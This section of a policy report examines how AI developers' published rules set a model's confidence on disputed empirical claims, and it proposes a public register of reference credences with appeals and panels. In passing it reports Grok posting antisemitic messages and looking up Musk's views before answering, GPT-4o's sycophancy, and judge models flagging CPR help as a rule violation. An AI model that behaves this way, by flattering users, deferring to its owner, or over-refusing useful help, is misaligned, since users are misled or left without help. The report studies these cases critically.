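Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced in January the document that the company uses to shape its Claude models. As it stood in June 2026, the document itself, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, had three passages that bear on disputed evidence:

- Anthropic wants Claude's stated confidence to match the evidence, even where that puts it at odds with "official scientific or government bodies".
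- On political and social topics, Claude should by default try to present several viewpoints where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.
- Operators may not instruct Claude to "provide false information that could deceive the user".

The first two passages lead to different answers on the jobs claim. A calibrated answer gives a likelihood, while a list of perspectives can omit one, which was the weakness of the "who holds what" option in Section 7. Anthropic probably wants both the likelihood and the perspectives, since it also treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. Where an official body and the evidence seem to conflict, the first passage in effect makes the model's own reading of the evidence the source, but Anthropic doesn't require anyone to publish that reading.

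The rules for operators are clearer for extreme cases than for those in between. Suppose an employers' association builds an assistant on Claude. It may limit the assistant to discussing payroll software, or turn off balanced perspectives, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. It may not have the assistant tell members that job losses are certain. But the association might want the assistant to mention only the top of the range, "up to 95%". Anthropic's ban on creating false impressions through selective emphasis should rule that out, but the permission to turn off balance could be read to allow it. A published reference credence would settle the case, because the operator could then choose the topics and the tone but not the number.

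OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a text reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users and developers (OpenAI's word for operators) may openly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

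OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a ranking of instructions that separates hard rules, which users and operators can't override, from defaults, which they can. Tone and style are defaults that can change with context. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but they change only on explicit instruction, so a user who wants "a different factual stance" has to ask for it. OpenAI also promises never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity.

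That is slightly at odds with OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), which assured users that ChatGPT's personal settings "don't change the facts". An explicit request can apparently change which facts the model asserts. This is harmless if a user asks for a speech arguing that minimum wages never reduce employment, because she knows she asked for a one-sided argument. Anthropic similarly distinguishes sincere assertions from performances. A reference credence should apply whenever someone sincerely asks how likely the claim is, even if the same person has just requested the speech.

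An operator that is open about its agenda is a harder case. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which covers an earlier version of the Spec, reports that operators could not present an assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and could lose access if they broke OpenAI's policies. A trade union's assistant that declares its allegiance might therefore be free to play down job losses. The declaration helps, but members would still be misled about how likely those losses are unless the assistant also gave them the reference credence.

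The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Disputes over how confident to be are among those difficult cases.

Google has published less. Under its guidelines for the Gemini app, medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus counts as a harmful inaccuracy. That makes consensus the source, which doesn't work for the meat claim because the rival panels disagree.

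xAI has posted Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions sent with every conversation) since May 2025. Prompts from that July told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims after Grok posted antisemitic messages. The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, and xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Outsiders caught this because Grok displayed its searches. A preference absorbed in training would have left no such trace.

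None of the four companies names a source for the credence when experts dispute how strong the evidence is.

### OpenAI's measure of political bias

In October 2025 OpenAI also published a way to measure slant, in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

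- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a valid reason

None of these measures stated confidence. Suppose the union organiser's answer in Section 8 had given 50% where the restaurant owner's gave 65%. Both answers would be polite, offer no opinion, cover gains and losses, and refuse nothing. Both could score well, because the grader assesses one answer at a time and the fault lies in the difference between them.

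The results are still informative about other kinds of slant. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones, most of all on charged liberal prompts. The company estimated that under 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias, counting only the five listed faults. That could be up to 100,000 responses in every billion. OpenAI wrote the prompts, the reference answers and the grading instructions, and it left out behaviour tied to web search, where the choice of sources matters most.

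### Whether models follow the published rules

Ahmed and colleagues, at Stanford and Virginia Tech, argued that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. They wrote 20 test prompts for each rule and had the judge mark each answer as compliant or not. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. For Google they used a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, so that figure is weak evidence of how well Gemini follows its current guidelines.

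These rates depend on the judge as well as the model. One OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm favoured generic advice and disclaimers over detailed help. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, though CPR would prevent the harm. A judge model could make the same kind of error with credences. Under a rule that called for "appropriate uncertainty", it might mark "about 65%" as overconfident and pass an answer that conveyed no likelihood. A rule that specifies a number is easier to audit than one with that wording.

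OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. At a Harvard event in September, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's in-house think tank said he couldn't promise that Claude follows its constitution every time, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). He suggested a competition to find cases of Claude breaking it. That would also be an easy way to look for slanted credences, since an entrant would need only two prompts and a published figure.

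### The federal rules on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

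The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy, and a channel for users to report outputs that break the principles. Contracts must make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment. Under the order, a vendor that fails to fix a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

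The order doesn't define "reliable information", and the agency that buys the model judges compliance without a panel of outside experts. An agency could therefore reject an answer that gives a range with reasons at each end, even though such an answer would seem to meet the uncertainty requirement exactly. Suppose the Department of Agriculture bought an assistant that told users that eating less red meat probably lowers their risk of early death a little. The department's January 2026 guidelines count red meat among the good sources of protein, so an official could call the answer ideological. The vendor would then have to decide whether keeping the contract was worth the dispute.

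Under the order, vendors can comply by disclosing the judgements behind a model through its specification, evaluations or other documents, without revealing the model's weights. A public list of reference credences and their sources would be one such disclosure.

On the day the budget office issued its guidance, Trump signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs" would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The word "truthful" is clear enough for a settled fact, but for the jobs claim, a regulator would have to settle on its own reference credence before it could tell whether a state had forced a model away from the truth.

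### Objections to each candidate, and replies

The usual objection to letting developers choose the source is that nobody elected them. At the Harvard event, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic openly acknowledges its document is not a constitution in the law-school sense of "flowing from the governed". He was one of more than a dozen outside reviewers of the text, along with a California judge and a Vatican official. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hasn't specified who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. He proposes that Anthropic always consult the lead author and the latest Claude model, and announce publicly when it overrides either. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to its Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves them, but everyone in that process works for OpenAI.

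Developers have no mandate to choose the source, but neither do newspaper editors or encyclopaedia authors, and a developer that declines to choose still releases a model with some lean on the jobs claim. Developers therefore can't avoid responsibility for the choice, but that doesn't mean they should make all of it themselves. They could keep control of the procedure, which has to connect to training and testing, and let others decide the disputed inputs.

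Governments have a stake in many of the claims, such as those about the effects of the minimum wages they set. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, on the grounds that studies haven't ruled out a link. Large studies had repeatedly found no link. An AI system that copied official confidence would have changed its own confidence to match. Officials can also apply pressure informally. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that officials in the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to take down posts about covid-19.

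Governments are better placed to require disclosure than to supply the reference credence. A law could require developers to publish their sources for disputed claims without giving any official a say in the credence. Still, voters can remove a government, but not a developer or a nutrition panel, and some official bodies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, work at arm's length from ministers.

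Expert panels choose their own members, or their organisers do. This matters most when only one panel covers a topic, because there is no other panel to compare it with. On red meat, rival groups of researchers graded the evidence from much the same cohorts differently, so outsiders could see how much the choice of panel mattered. A developer that adopts only one panel's figure loses that information.

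If users could pick the source, many would pick the one that agrees with them. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to how it had weighted feedback signals, which suggests the risk of letting a system learn from what people like to hear. But adults choose their own newspapers, and a user should be able to ask for the credence under any reading on the published list, by name. "On the assumption that the broad low-wage studies are the right ones, about 45%" is accurate. Everyone who asks for that reading gets the same figure, and the default answer does not change.

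Members of the public have helped write rules for a model at least once. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. It was about as capable as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and somewhat less biased on a standard test. But those principles concerned values. A public vote on the jobs claim would be a survey of people who haven't read the studies. They could more usefully decide how the model presents the answer to them, such as whether it should lead with the average across states or the chance in their own state.

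The objection to having any reference at all is that giving everyone the same figure may make opinion uniform. Anthropic shares this worry and wants Claude to avoid homogenising people's views. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled the problem with computer simulations in which scientists choose between two treatments, test the one they think better and share results with their neighbours. When everyone sees everyone's results, an early run of bad luck can persuade the whole community to abandon the better treatment. When scientists share results with fewer neighbours, the community takes longer to settle but is right more often. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that this advantage holds only in a fairly narrow set of cases, when the problem is hard and the data are few.

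Minimum-wage research could be one of those cases. But the reference credence constrains what an AI system tells users, not which studies economists run, and researchers can use a published range with named disputes to see where to look. The risk would grow if funders or journals began to treat the central number as settled.

### A public register with recorded dissent

The simplest arrangement is a register, which is a public page for each claim. For the weak jobs claim, an entry based on Section 7's illustrative figures could look like this:

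| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A 10–25% rise in a US state's minimum wage lowers employment over three years among the workers whose pay it raises (average over such rises) |
| Reference credence | 0.45 to 0.95, centred on 0.7 |
| Source | Four readings of Dube and Zipperer's collection of studies |
| Judgement added | Shared error of 0.15, a placeholder until someone runs an expert survey |
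| Open disputes | Which workers to count; whether to divide jobs by population |
| Dissent | Each camp's own credence, with its reasons |
| Dates | Last change, next review, and all earlier versions |

OpenAI keeps a public change log for the Model Spec, and xAI posts its prompts, but no developer appears to keep a similar public record for factual claims. Such a register wouldn't need to cover everything users ask about. The 100 topics in OpenAI's bias test would be a reasonable start.

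Recording dissent has a longer history. The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts to vote in public on new drugs and explain their votes, though it need not follow them. In November 2020, 10 of 11 panellists voted that the evidence did not show the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab to be effective, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the next year, three panellists resigned, and a congressional investigation followed. The vote didn't stop the approval, but it let the public see that the agency had overridden its experts. A developer that set its own credence outside the range its outside experts had publicly recorded would be exposed in the same way.

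### An appeal route

Facebook's covid-19 policy shows the risk of relying on official confidence without a good way to contest it. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, the company began removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when scientists and governments were openly debating whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory. For three months, users couldn't argue the point on the platform because the company had treated a dispute about confidence as settled fact.

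Later that year the *BMJ*, a medical journal, objected when a fact-checking firm working for Facebook labelled one of its investigations as missing context. The same firm handled the complaint and kept the label. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds through a trust, is better designed. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, though its broader policy recommendations don't.

An appeal against a reference credence should be based on stated grounds, such as an arithmetical error, a missing reading, or new evidence that shifts a reading's log-odds by the 0.5 specified in Section 7. Identical letters from an advocacy group would then count as one argument, however many the group sends.

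Neumark would have good grounds to appeal the entry above, because all four readings come from Dube and Zipperer's collection, which leaves out the 31 studies described in Section 2 that have no usable wage estimate. If someone found a fair way to add them and the median moved from −0.13 to −0.20, the credence under this fifth reading would be about 0.90, with the same allowance for shared error. The appeal would succeed, but the central number would rise only from 0.71 to 0.75 and the range wouldn't change.

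### Panels that both sides choose

Someone independent has to rule on appeals and on which disputed choices stay open. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, which has a mixed record. In this method, opponents design a test together, often with a neutral arbiter, and publish the result jointly.

Kahneman's own case went well. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and keeps rising for most others.

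Other attempts have changed fewer minds. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed in advance on predictions that a study of 256 people would test. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spend eight weeks discussing the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried and sceptical groups ended with medians of about 20% and 0.1% respectively, hardly closer than at the start. The organisers did get a list of the events that would change each side's estimate.

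The jobs dispute looks more like the one about happiness. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reproduced the 2019 result before changing the choices behind it, so the two sides agree on the data and the starting point. A joint project could agree in advance on what evidence would show that workers leave states that raise their minimum wage. No such project seems to exist yet for either of this report's running examples.

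For a standing panel, each camp could name two members, and those members could choose the rest together, as often happens in commercial arbitration. Neither side would then control the result. But a dispute can have more than two sides, and Section 1 described three summaries of the minimum-wage literature. Economists who think the evidence supports no strong conclusion would need seats too, or the panel would be full of people with confident views.

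Deciding who counts as a side is the riskiest step. If anyone with an organised following could name members, climate sceptics would get half a panel on a question that isn't in serious dispute. In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a climate assessment by five scientists picked by the energy secretary, all known for doubting mainstream conclusions. More than 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal, and the department dissolved the group in September. A camp could reasonably qualify if its reading has survived peer review and a meaningful share of specialists endorse it in an anonymous survey. The threshold for that share (a tenth, say) would be arbitrary, and the developer should publish it before anyone applies.

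### Review dates

Fixed dates prevent neglect only if someone funds the work. Cochrane, an international network that publishes medical reviews, once expected its authors to update every review within two years. Many couldn't keep up, and Cochrane moved to deciding case by case which reviews to update. The US Preventive Services Task Force aims to update its recommendations about every five years, and the dietary guidelines also follow a five-year cycle. In minimum-wage research, a five-year cycle would have missed both Dube and Zipperer's review and much of the argument about it.

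A yearly review date combined with Section 7's triggers would suit both running claims. The yearly check can be short, because it usually only has to confirm that the accumulated changes are still below 0.5. If nobody does the check by that date, the system should keep using the credence and tell users how old it is, because withdrawing it would leave the model relying on whatever lean it picked up in training.
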